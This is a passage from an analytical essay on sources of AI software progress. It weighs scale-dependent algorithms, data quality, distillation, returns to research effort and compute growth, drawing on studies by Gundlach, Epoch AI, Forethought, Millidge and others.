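Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the correction saves. They assumed the 2022 team's formula for the loss was correct, worked out the loss a model would reach with Kaplan's proportions, and then calculated how much compute would reach the same loss with the better proportions. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. The gain rises without any new discovery, because Kaplan's proportions get steadily worse as budgets grow.

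Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is also why the mistake lasted until 2022. It made little difference until training runs were huge, and exposing it took a series of expensive runs. The 3.7× figure is based on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule until then. For many models, outsiders don't know what proportions the developers chose, so the figure is closer to the possible gain from the correction than to the actual gain.

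### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues dated these curves using the growth of training compute in notable models, 4.1× a year. The best models of 2023 used more than the 1.3 × 10²² operations this trend gives for that year. At the trend's 2023 level of compute, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM is 3,360×. The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer with Kaplan's proportions contributes 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, including 2× from mixture-of-experts.

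Since these factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. The total gain of 3,360× is about 3.53 orders of magnitude. The new architecture accounts for 2.55 of these and the Chinchilla correction for 0.57, so the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on a log scale.

The result, 3,360×, is smaller than 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could each explain part of the gap. The yearly rates differ only modestly. Over the eleven years from 2012, 3,360× works out to about 2.1× a year and 22,000× to about 2.5×.

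Small developers would have seen much less progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same reconstruction gives an efficiency gain of about 20×. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance roughly every two years, would give 32× in a decade. Contrary to the usual view, better hardware may have contributed more than better algorithms at that scale.

Larger totals from earlier versions of the study still circulate. Epoch AI quotes a gain of over 20,000×, extrapolated to 10²³ operations. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also titled *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gives 6,930× for the period to 2023, twice the revised figure. The share of the gain from the two scale-dependent changes has varied much less. MIT FutureTech, where the study originated, put it at 91 per cent in a summary of the first version, which extrapolated to 2025 compute levels.

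### The same models with two rates of progress

Scale-dependent improvements make it hard to give a single rate of progress, because the rate depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year by the same method but with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the laboratory's efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, because LSTMs do relatively worse at each larger scale. Measured against a dense transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, the same models are 2 times more efficient in both the first year and the last, so the rate of progress is zero.

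Byrnes asks us to suppose that the transformer was *N* times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times more efficient at the scale of 2025, and that developers switched to it in 2018 and then only made their models bigger. The usual method would show an extra 10× improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or 39 per cent a year, even though nobody improved an algorithm after the switch.

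The first example's result of zero progress assumes that mixture-of-experts is worth 2× at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰. If either is right, the laboratory would make some progress against dense transformers too. The general point holds without this example, because a laboratory that changes nothing has a gain of exactly 1× over its own method of the year before, however fast its compute grows.

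A measured rate of software progress therefore includes both new discoveries and the growing value of old ones. Once compute stops growing, old discoveries stop gaining value, so any further progress has to come from new ones.

By the study's figures, later improvements on an early transformer with Kaplan's proportions were worth 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10×, at 2023 compute levels. Over the six years from 2017, that is roughly 1.5× a year. At that rate, with compute fixed, the 10,000-fold gain used as an example in the earlier sections would take about 24 years, instead of 8.4 at 3× a year. The slower rate leaves out most improvements in data and all of post-training, so it is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. Still, using a transformer instead of an LSTM as the reference changes the estimate by many years.

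A laboratory with a fixed budget can also gain a lot from a new idea. If someone in 2017 had already been training LSTMs with 10²² operations, switching to transformers would have brought an immediate efficiency gain of several hundred times. Under fixed compute, progress would come in jumps, with little in between. Gundlach and colleagues found only two scale-dependent improvements in eleven years, one much larger than the other, which is far too few to estimate how often more will come.

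### A model in which better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues express the problem in two formulas. In the standard one, capability *C* is the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*:

*C = A · T*

Researchers calculate *A* as *C/T*, the part of capability that compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way. The other formula is a deliberately extreme case of dependence on scale:

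*C = min(A, T) · T*

The expression min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough compute to take advantage of them. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Compute, *T* | Algorithms, *A* | Capability if *C = A · T* | Capability if *C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
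| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute at 100, raising *A* from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies capability by ten under the first formula. Under the second, capability stays at its ceiling of *T*², or 10,000. Raising compute to 1,000 then multiplies capability by 100. A researcher who calculated *C/T* would see it rise from 100 to 1,000 and report a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though *A* had stayed at 10,000. If the researcher then predicted another tenfold improvement with compute held at 1,000, the prediction would be wrong.

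Scale dependence also makes the effect of extra compute on capability an unreliable guide to the effect of better algorithms. Researchers often use the first to estimate the second, because it is easier to study, and assume that the two are equal. They are equal under the first formula, but under the second, when *A* is larger than *T*, 1 per cent more compute raises capability by about 2 per cent, while 1 per cent better algorithms do not raise it at all.

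Nobody thinks the second formula is literally true, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest why past progress might understate what is possible with fixed compute. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were scaling up. They had little incentive to look for methods that need far more compute than they had, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they might put the same effort into using a fixed budget better, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

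The argument is reasonable but has little evidence behind it yet. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their experiments were only slightly smaller than those in which researchers first explored many of the same innovations. So people were already looking for improvements at that scale, and most of the ones they found improved efficiency by less than 2×. But the largest laboratories didn't need to focus on small budgets, and nobody knows what they would have found if they had.

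### Extrapolating over five powers of ten

Cunningham and colleagues say the study shows "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. The experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. The largest LSTM run used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to about five orders of magnitude beyond it. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. He finds the idea intuitively plausible, since some architectures are known to scale better than others, but does not want to rely too much on one paper.

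The curves fit the data closely, with a margin of at most 0.001 on each exponent, but that margin covers only statistical error. Gundlach and colleagues therefore varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. When they kept the curve at its measured value at 10¹⁶ operations and changed only its slope, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range is the fairer test, because changing only the exponent also shifts the curve away from the measured losses. That range includes 22,000×, so a modest error in the slopes could explain the whole 6.5× gap. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

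The most likely source of such an error is the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so the LSTMs may perform below their potential, especially at larger sizes. That would make their curve too shallow and overstate the transformer's advantage. To guard against this, the team tuned learning rates separately for each family. They also dropped dropout, a standard LSTM technique that randomly switches off units during training, after finding that it raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. They tried two-layer LSTMs as well, which did worse than single-layer ones.

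Other settings could still matter. The LSTMs learned from stretches of 32 tokens, following earlier practice, while the transformers worked with 128. The shorter stretches may have held the LSTMs back. But 128 tokens is also very short by current standards, and transformers might gain more from longer texts. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could change the result. They note that researchers long believed that, for training transformers, plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, until a 2025 study found that the difference was very small with the right settings.

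Earlier evidence is mixed on whether architecture affects the scaling exponent. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale better than LSTMs in speech modeling. But several other studies found that changing the architecture or optimizer hardly affects the exponent, and in much theoretical work it depends mainly on the data. For transformers, at least, the new measurement agrees with previous ones. Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and similar text, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106.

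Another reason to treat the 3,360× total as a rough figure is that it multiplies gains from two sets of curves that do not quite match. The formula behind the Chinchilla correction comes from the 2022 team's data and implies an exponent of about 0.154, whereas the new experiments give 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such differences to the tokenizer and the training text.

The study stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reasoning models and nearly all of the recent work on reinforcement learning. Byrnes notes that it also omits the techniques that made very long inputs practical, which he considers important but can't quantify. He was puzzled that the first version appeared to explain the whole historical gain without them, and guessed that it contained an offsetting error. The revised total leaves more of the gain unexplained, and the omitted techniques could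 account for some of it.

Recent experience also suggests that dependence on scale is not the whole explanation. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which should not have happened if efficiency improved only when training runs grew. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause, although better data could also change the slope of the curve.

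### Whether the past is still a guide

Forethought accepts that most past gains in pre-training depended on scale and suspects that the same is true of post-training. For instance, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Small models may succeed too rarely, and several studies have found that these models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence, and nobody has yet measured the gain from this kind of training at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training.

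Even so, Forethought considers the history of scale-dependent algorithms only "weak evidence" against inferring future progress from past progress, because the correction could go either way. With totals from the first version of the MIT study, holding compute at 10¹⁸ operations cuts the overall gain from 21,400× to 155×. Forethought estimates that this lengthens efficiency's doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. If the future resembles the past, progress at fixed compute should be around half as fast as people had thought. But almost all of the 155× still comes from the transformer, and without it the doubling time would be far longer.

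The case for faster progress is that each new scale may bring its own useful methods. If developers reach 10³² operations, they may find improvements that were worthless or invisible at 10²⁷, and nobody can infer their number or size from the improvements found so far. They might also be easier to find. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, whereas at a small scale a poor implementation could hide the advantage. An idea that would give a 3× gain if discovered now might give 100× if discovered later, when training runs are larger.

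Gundlach and colleagues draw a less optimistic conclusion from the same reasoning. If good methods look unimpressive in small tests, or even do worse than the old ones, researchers without enough compute will overlook them. A limit on compute would then slow the discovery of new methods as well as reduce the benefit from existing ones.

"Weak evidence" is fair if training runs keep growing about as fast as they have. If compute growth slows sharply, the evidence seems stronger than Forethought allows. The forecaster then has to assume either that new discoveries will come much faster than they did between 2017 and 2023, or that better data and post-training will make up the difference.

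## How much of the gain came from better data

A model can reach a given score with less compute because its developers improved the training method or because they trained it on better data. Most estimates of software progress can't separate the two. In a 2025 essay, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued that better data has mattered far more than the name "algorithmic progress" suggests.

### The case for data

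Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growing compute and a remainder. Millidge would split the remainder into algorithms and data, and he thinks data makes up a large fraction of it. He sees few changes of method that had a big effect in the roughly three years before he wrote. The main ones, both of which depend heavily on data, are mid-training, in which developers switch to more carefully chosen material towards the end of pre-training, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

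Millidge's best example compares Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's datasets, which are larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. He also expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on the kind of text GPT-3 learned from would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Probably nobody ever trained such a model, so it is easy to mistake the benefit of newer data for a benefit of scale.

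Millidge likens this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the generations. Llama 2 was trained on mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge numbers of synthetic maths, coding and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 might still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but models aren't tested on those.

He offers no detailed measurements and admits that the argument is "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison also mixes several causes, since training on a larger dataset takes more compute and Qwen3 had newer post-training. The example makes it hard to believe that architecture explains much of the improvement, but it doesn't show how much of it came from better data.

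AI developers spend heavily on data, which suggests they think it matters. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it from large AI laboratories. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

Whether better data can explain a published rate depends on how the researchers measured capability. The 2024 estimate of about 3× a year uses loss on fixed collections of text. Byrnes, replying to comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that better training data lowers such a loss only slightly, even if it raises benchmark scores a lot. One reader took the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* left unexplained to be the contribution of data. A co-author of the study, in the replies to a repost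 of Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, said that they do not claim this, since the study also measures loss and not performance on tasks. Better data is therefore a more convincing explanation for the 6× to 20× a year that researchers get from benchmarks than for the 3× they get from loss.

### How developers improve the data

The oldest way to improve training data is to filter web text and adjust the mix of topics. Recent filters are often models trained to predict which documents will improve performance.

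NVIDIA's *CLIMB* automates the choice of data mixture. It groups documents by meaning, trains small models on different mixtures of the groups, and uses the results to predict which mixture to try next. The researchers chose their mixture for its scores on practice questions from three tests of common sense and school science, and models trained on it also did better on all their other benchmarks. Fitting data to a test can evidently bring gains beyond that test, at least on similar tests.

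Synthetic data is material that a model writes, such as paraphrased web pages or maths problems with worked solutions. It lets developers produce more of whatever the web lacks. They also pay experts, such as doctors and people with PhDs, to write questions, answers and explanations of their reasoning. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

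For reinforcement learning, developers buy or build environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Some are near-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb or Amazon. In others, the model must rebuild a complex piece of real software.

Whether all this counts as data is partly a matter of definition. One of Byrnes's commenters would classify better synthetic data as an algorithmic improvement, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned the board game Go from games it played against itself. Environments for checking answers were also of little use until developers had a training method that could use them. For a forecast, the label matters less than whether the source of improvement can run out.

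### Who pays for the teacher

Ho's example of distillation is DistilBERT, a model trained on the outputs of a larger one, Google's early language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train.

Suppose training BERT took 100 units of compute, and training DistilBERT as its student took 3. Counting only the student's compute gives an efficiency gain of about 33×. But a developer who had neither model would need 103 units to get the student, slightly more than for BERT alone. If BERT were the teacher for ten students of that size, each student's share would be 13 units, a gain of nearly 8×. As Epoch AI points out, studies of software progress normally count only the student's compute. They also normally leave out the compute that larger models use to generate synthetic data.

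Outsiders often can't tell which models were trained with distillation. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a set of estimates posted on the forum LessWrong, warns that distillation may have inflated its results for older Qwen models, although their documentation does not mention it. The documentation for Qwen3 does mention it, so the gain Scher found by comparing two Qwen models may be partly due to a larger model whose compute Scher did not count.

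In another comment on Byrnes's post, a reader argued that distillation should produce a single jump in efficiency, because afterwards small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that the gains continue as long as the large models being distilled keep improving. For example, one developer might distil an early version of Claude into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another might distil a much better version into one with 40 billion and get the same scores. He thinks this is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year. If so, efficiency gains in small models depend on continued progress among the largest, and would eventually slow if the largest stopped improving.

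But distillation can't fully explain fast software progress. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast rates, and he isn't convinced that distillation's effect is large enough to explain all of the progress.

### Crossing old and new methods with old and new data

Millidge suggested training an old and a new architecture on both old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. He strongly expected the datasets to be the main source. In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment of this kind for pre-training.

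For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly known recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model, and include changes to the optimizer, normalisation and positional encoding. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier selected from crawls of the whole web.

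The researchers trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They adjusted the balance between model size and data for each combination, and gave every model the same tokenizer and maximum text length. Loss can't be compared fairly across models trained on different datasets, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

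| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both together | 1.57× | About 15× |

Better data contributed much more than the recipes. The researchers describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from the recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data is about 1.9 times as large.

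Together, the newest recipe and dataset measured about 15× more efficient than the 2019 pair, compared with the 44× expected if their separate gains multiplied. The error bars don't explain the difference, because the low ends of the two separate ranges still multiply to 26×, while the joint range reaches only 20×. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, a developer who has already switched to the new data gets only 1.25× more from the new recipe, compared with 3.7× on the 2019 data.

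This seems to conflict with another of the experiment's results. The researchers found that the two improvements are mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the dataset explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But effects that add in the score multiply as compute gains only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for every combination of recipe and dataset. The curves may well bend or differ in slope. The 88 per cent also describes the fit across all the combinations, each trained once at a single compute budget, while the joint gain depends only on the oldest pair and the newest. The 15× is the safer figure for a forecast because it comes from comparing two complete systems.

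Even the joint rate of 1.57× a year is well below the 2024 study's 3×. The researchers say their figure may be too low because they worked at small scale with short texts, where some improvements bring little benefit, and left out better tokenizers, synthetic data and expert data. The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

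Their results may also overstate how much better data matters at the frontier. A large model has more capacity to spare for poor text than a small one does. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a bigger dataset of lower average quality.

The gain from better recipes may be larger than 3.7×. Much research on models has gone into making large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. At 10¹⁹ operations, a less stable recipe may work well enough that the improved one shows almost no gain. At 10²⁵, the old recipe might fail, leaving no compute-equivalent gain to measure.

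### Dividing up a 600-fold saving

Nanochat gives another view of the same period. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits its 600-fold saving over GPT-2 to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without saying how much each contributed. Byrnes's guesses for hardware and the learning algorithm leave a factor of 20, which he divides between optimization and data:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Per year, over seven years |
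|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | 1.26× |
| Optimization for the particular hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| Total | 600× | 2.5× |

Optimization here means the chip-specific engineering that Byrnes suspects Amodei of counting twice. Byrnes expects it to reach a limit for any given set-up, since a chip cannot be busy more than 100 per cent of the time. His estimate for data reflects the difference between GPT-2's training text, scraped from pages linked on Reddit, and FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected collection of educational pages much better suited to tests of reasoning and knowledge.

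Only the hardware factor follows from a published trend. Byrnes guessed the others, choosing them to fit his general picture and the known total. Raising the learning-algorithm factor to 10× and lowering the data factor to 4× would give the same 600×. His guess for the learning algorithm works out to 1.26× a year, close to the September experiment's result of 1.24× for recipes. This is mildly reassuring because the experiment came later and used training runs not much smaller than nanochat's.

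Later work on nanochat tests the effect of the data more directly. The public *nanochat* repository lists the time needed to match GPT-2 on eight chips. In March 2026, switching from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, the dataset NVIDIA built with CLIMB, cut that time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.37× speedup. A few days later, code changes found by an automated research system cut it to 1.80 hours, a further 1.12× speedup.

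The first of those gains is only an approximate measure of the effect of better data, because the ClimbMix run also used a slightly smaller model and more text per parameter. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy repeated the run seven times, and the average score just passed GPT-2's, but three of the seven runs fell short. The score combines 22 tests, including a set of science questions called ARC. NVIDIA had used the easier part of ARC to choose the mixture, so some of the saving may come from a closer match between the data and the test. Newer datasets also don't always help. Karpathy had tried several others before ClimbMix, and all of them did worse than FineWeb-Edu.

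### Whether data can keep improving

Nearly all the datasets in the September experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web. Developers can keep finding better ways to select from it, but each improvement leaves less to gain, and filtering can't add good pages that nobody wrote. If the gains from data ended and recipes kept improving at 1.24× a year, the 10,000-fold gain used as an example earlier would take 43 years with compute fixed, compared with 20 at the joint rate of 1.57×. With compute growing fourfold a year, it would take 5.8 years instead of 5.0. These rates are too low to use as forecasts because they leave out post-training, the source of much recent progress. But they show how much a forecast with fixed compute depends on data continuing to improve.

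Synthetic data and environments have no equally obvious limit, because developers can keep making them. A commenter on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* described large AI companies as pipelines that identify a valuable skill their models lack, build environments to teach it, and add them to the next big training run. The commenter thought such a pipeline might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if the models still needed far more examples than a person does. Millidge doubts that this leads to AGI, because covering every human skill in turn would be extremely expensive and slow. He also thinks needing so much hand-made data suggests that the models lack some essential ability to learn.

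Much of this disagreement is about how far training on one task improves performance on others. If the gains carry over widely, each new environment helps with many jobs, and covering the rest costs less. The commenter mentioned that Claude was getting better at the game Pokémon without having trained on it, but also wished someone would work out what it would cost to give every major job as much training as maths and coding have had. Companies disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to check. Forethought thinks that skills from reinforcement learning still carry over only fairly narrowly. If that continues, it says, developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it, which could delay automation significantly.

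Forethought is less worried about what happens afterwards. It argues in its essay that a shortage of data would slow, but not prevent, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems do the research and progress speeds up even though compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

A shortage of data should not matter much, on this view, because better software means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Improving the quality of the data will be harder. So far developers have mostly extracted knowledge that people already have, by filtering out bad text or recording experts at work. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks they can, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and a model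 can produce better work by thinking for longer, though this takes compute.

AI systems will also need to learn about their own inventions. Today's models learned about the transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. No such material will exist for a newly invented method, and a few papers about it would not be enough for models that need many examples. The models could generate more practice material, and Forethought calls the resources this would take a "paradigm tax".

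Forethought expects these obstacles to slow every stage of progress by roughly the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each took 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the obstacles more than doubled the length of the whole process.

The conclusion depends on the proportion staying roughly constant. If making better data became harder with every step beyond human ability, so that the three advances took 2, 4 and 8 times as long, each would take 24 months and the acceleration would disappear. Nobody has measured how the difficulty grows, because the data developers use today still comes largely from people. Forethought sees an early indication in the many areas where data quality has already been approaching the level of human experts. If software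 progress there has not slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, passing that level probably has little effect.

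## Whether compute and research effort can keep growing

Better methods and better data come from research, and AI laboratories put many more people and chips into research every year. Part of the recent pace may therefore be due to this growth in research effort. If so, progress would slow when that growth slows, even if researchers still had good ideas.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while output per researcher fell sharply. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept hiring researchers, and keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many as it did in the early 1970s.

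### The return to research

Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. In a simple form it is:

*g = c · Rᵐ / Aⁿ*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *g* is its growth rate, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *m* describes how much research speeds up when more effort is applied at once. The exponent *n* describes how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises.

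If effort stays the same, *A* keeps rising, so the bottom of the fraction grows and progress slows. For *g* to stay constant, the top and the bottom have to grow at the same rate. The top grows *m* times as fast as *R*, and the bottom grows *n* times as fast as *A*. Therefore:

*return to research = growth rate of A / growth rate of R = m / n*

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a yearly tripling is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. With a return of 1, effort that triples every year supports a 3× yearly gain in efficiency, and effort that grows 1.5× a year supports a 1.5× gain. With a return of 2, effort that grows 1.5× a year would support a yearly gain of 1.5², or 2.25×.

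Ideas can get harder to find even where the return to research is high. The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold over about 45 years, which is only 6 or 7 per cent a year, and this kept chip density doubling every two years. That implies a return of about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of chip density.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of AI research effort by averaging the growth of researchers, experimental compute, and the compute that runs AI models as research assistants, each weighted by its share of spending. These weights are right if laboratories divide their budgets sensibly. Suppose salaries are a third of the budget and compute is the rest. If staff doubles each year and compute quadruples, effort grows about 3.2× a year. Laboratories don't publish these shares, so the real calculation is rougher. Cunningham and colleagues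 use 3× a year for both effort and efficiency, which gives a return of 1.

The efficiency figure is the 2024 estimate for pre-training, and the return is only as reliable as that estimate. The return is about 2.1 if efficiency improves 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and about 0.4 if it improves 1.5× a year. If growth in effort slowed to 1.5× a year, efficiency would eventually improve 2.3× a year with the higher return and 1.2× a year with the lower one.

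### Why progress would slow gradually

The formula for the return holds only while efficiency grows at a roughly constant rate. If both exponents are 1, the efficiency that researchers add each year is proportional to their effort, so total efficiency depends on all the research done so far. If effort has been tripling every year and then grows more slowly, researchers still add at least as much efficiency each year as before, and at first that addition is still large relative to the total. Efficiency's growth rate therefore falls gradually, as the total becomes larger relative to each year's addition.

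| Year after the change | Gain if effort keeps tripling | Gain if effort grows 1.5× a year | Gain if effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0× | 2.4× | 2.1× |
| 2 | 3.0× | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| 3 | 3.0× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 5 | 3.0× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| Total over five years | 243× | 19× | 6.5× |

A forecaster who applied the formula in the first year of the middle case would divide the growth rate for a 2.4× gain by the rate for a 1.5× increase in effort. This would give a return of 2.1, twice the true value, and the forecaster might conclude that progress hardly depended on growing effort.

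The long-run difference is much larger. With training compute fixed, the 10,000-fold gain used as an example in earlier sections takes 8.4 years if research effort keeps tripling every year, about 20 if it grows 1.5× a year, and roughly 9,000 if it stops growing. The last figure depends heavily on the exponents. If both are 0.5, the return is still 1, but the gain takes 180 years. An estimate of the return alone is therefore little help in predicting what a laboratory with a constant research effort could do.

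### How fast the inputs are growing

Most recent figures for compute come from Epoch AI, and those for staff from the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Input | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | About 5× (4–6×) | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2024 and 2025 | About 4× | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | 3× | Epoch AI |
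| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | About 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Staff at frontier laboratories | 2023–2025 | 2–3× | Cunningham and colleagues |

Spending has grown just as fast. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Our latest work*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year, and OpenAI's 3×.

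The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than the leading laboratories' use of them. Chip sales grew about 6× in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and have since grown 2.5× a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The total stock of chips accumulates like research in the example above, so if sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the stock will gradually fall from 3× a year towards 2.5×.

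Laboratories can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 4× a year and the world's grew 2.5×, they would be using the world's entire supply within about three years.

Laboratories also have little room to speed up research by shifting their compute towards experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, so the other 90 per cent already went to experiments of various kinds. From now on, experimental compute can hardly grow faster than total research compute.

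The staff figures are uncertain because total headcount includes salespeople and lawyers. Whitfill and colleagues use a growth rate of only 1.6× a year for OpenAI. Headcount can't triple every year for long. A company that started with 5,000 employees would have more than 1.2 million after five years. If human researchers are an essential input, growth may reach this limit before any limit on chips.

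### What could slow the growth of compute

Training runs have become longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to this. This source of growth has already started to run out. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, because chips and methods would go out of date before they finished. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow roughly 3× a year instead of 4.8×, unless developers bought chips faster.

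A shortage of chips has already affected at least one model. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI explains that a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips for customers and experiments, and reinforcement learning offered a way to improve that took less compute. He calls it unrealistic to make models a hundred times larger every two years, since capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. Doing so every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing nearly fivefold a year.

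Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise go to research, though the revenue helps pay for more chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Running AI agents depends on memory and fast links between chips, as well as on arithmetic. By an index that includes memory and these links, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6×. Counting only operations therefore understated the growth in capacity to run agents, though it would overstate that growth if memory became scarce.

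Electricity is a more visible constraint. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for the power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that computing capacity has grown faster, with the record doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with the same power. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost around $35 billion. Six more doublings, which would take five years at the recent rate, would bring a site of that size to 70 gigawatts, about the output of 70 large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't reduce the total power needed. Local opposition also limits construction, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American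 data centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

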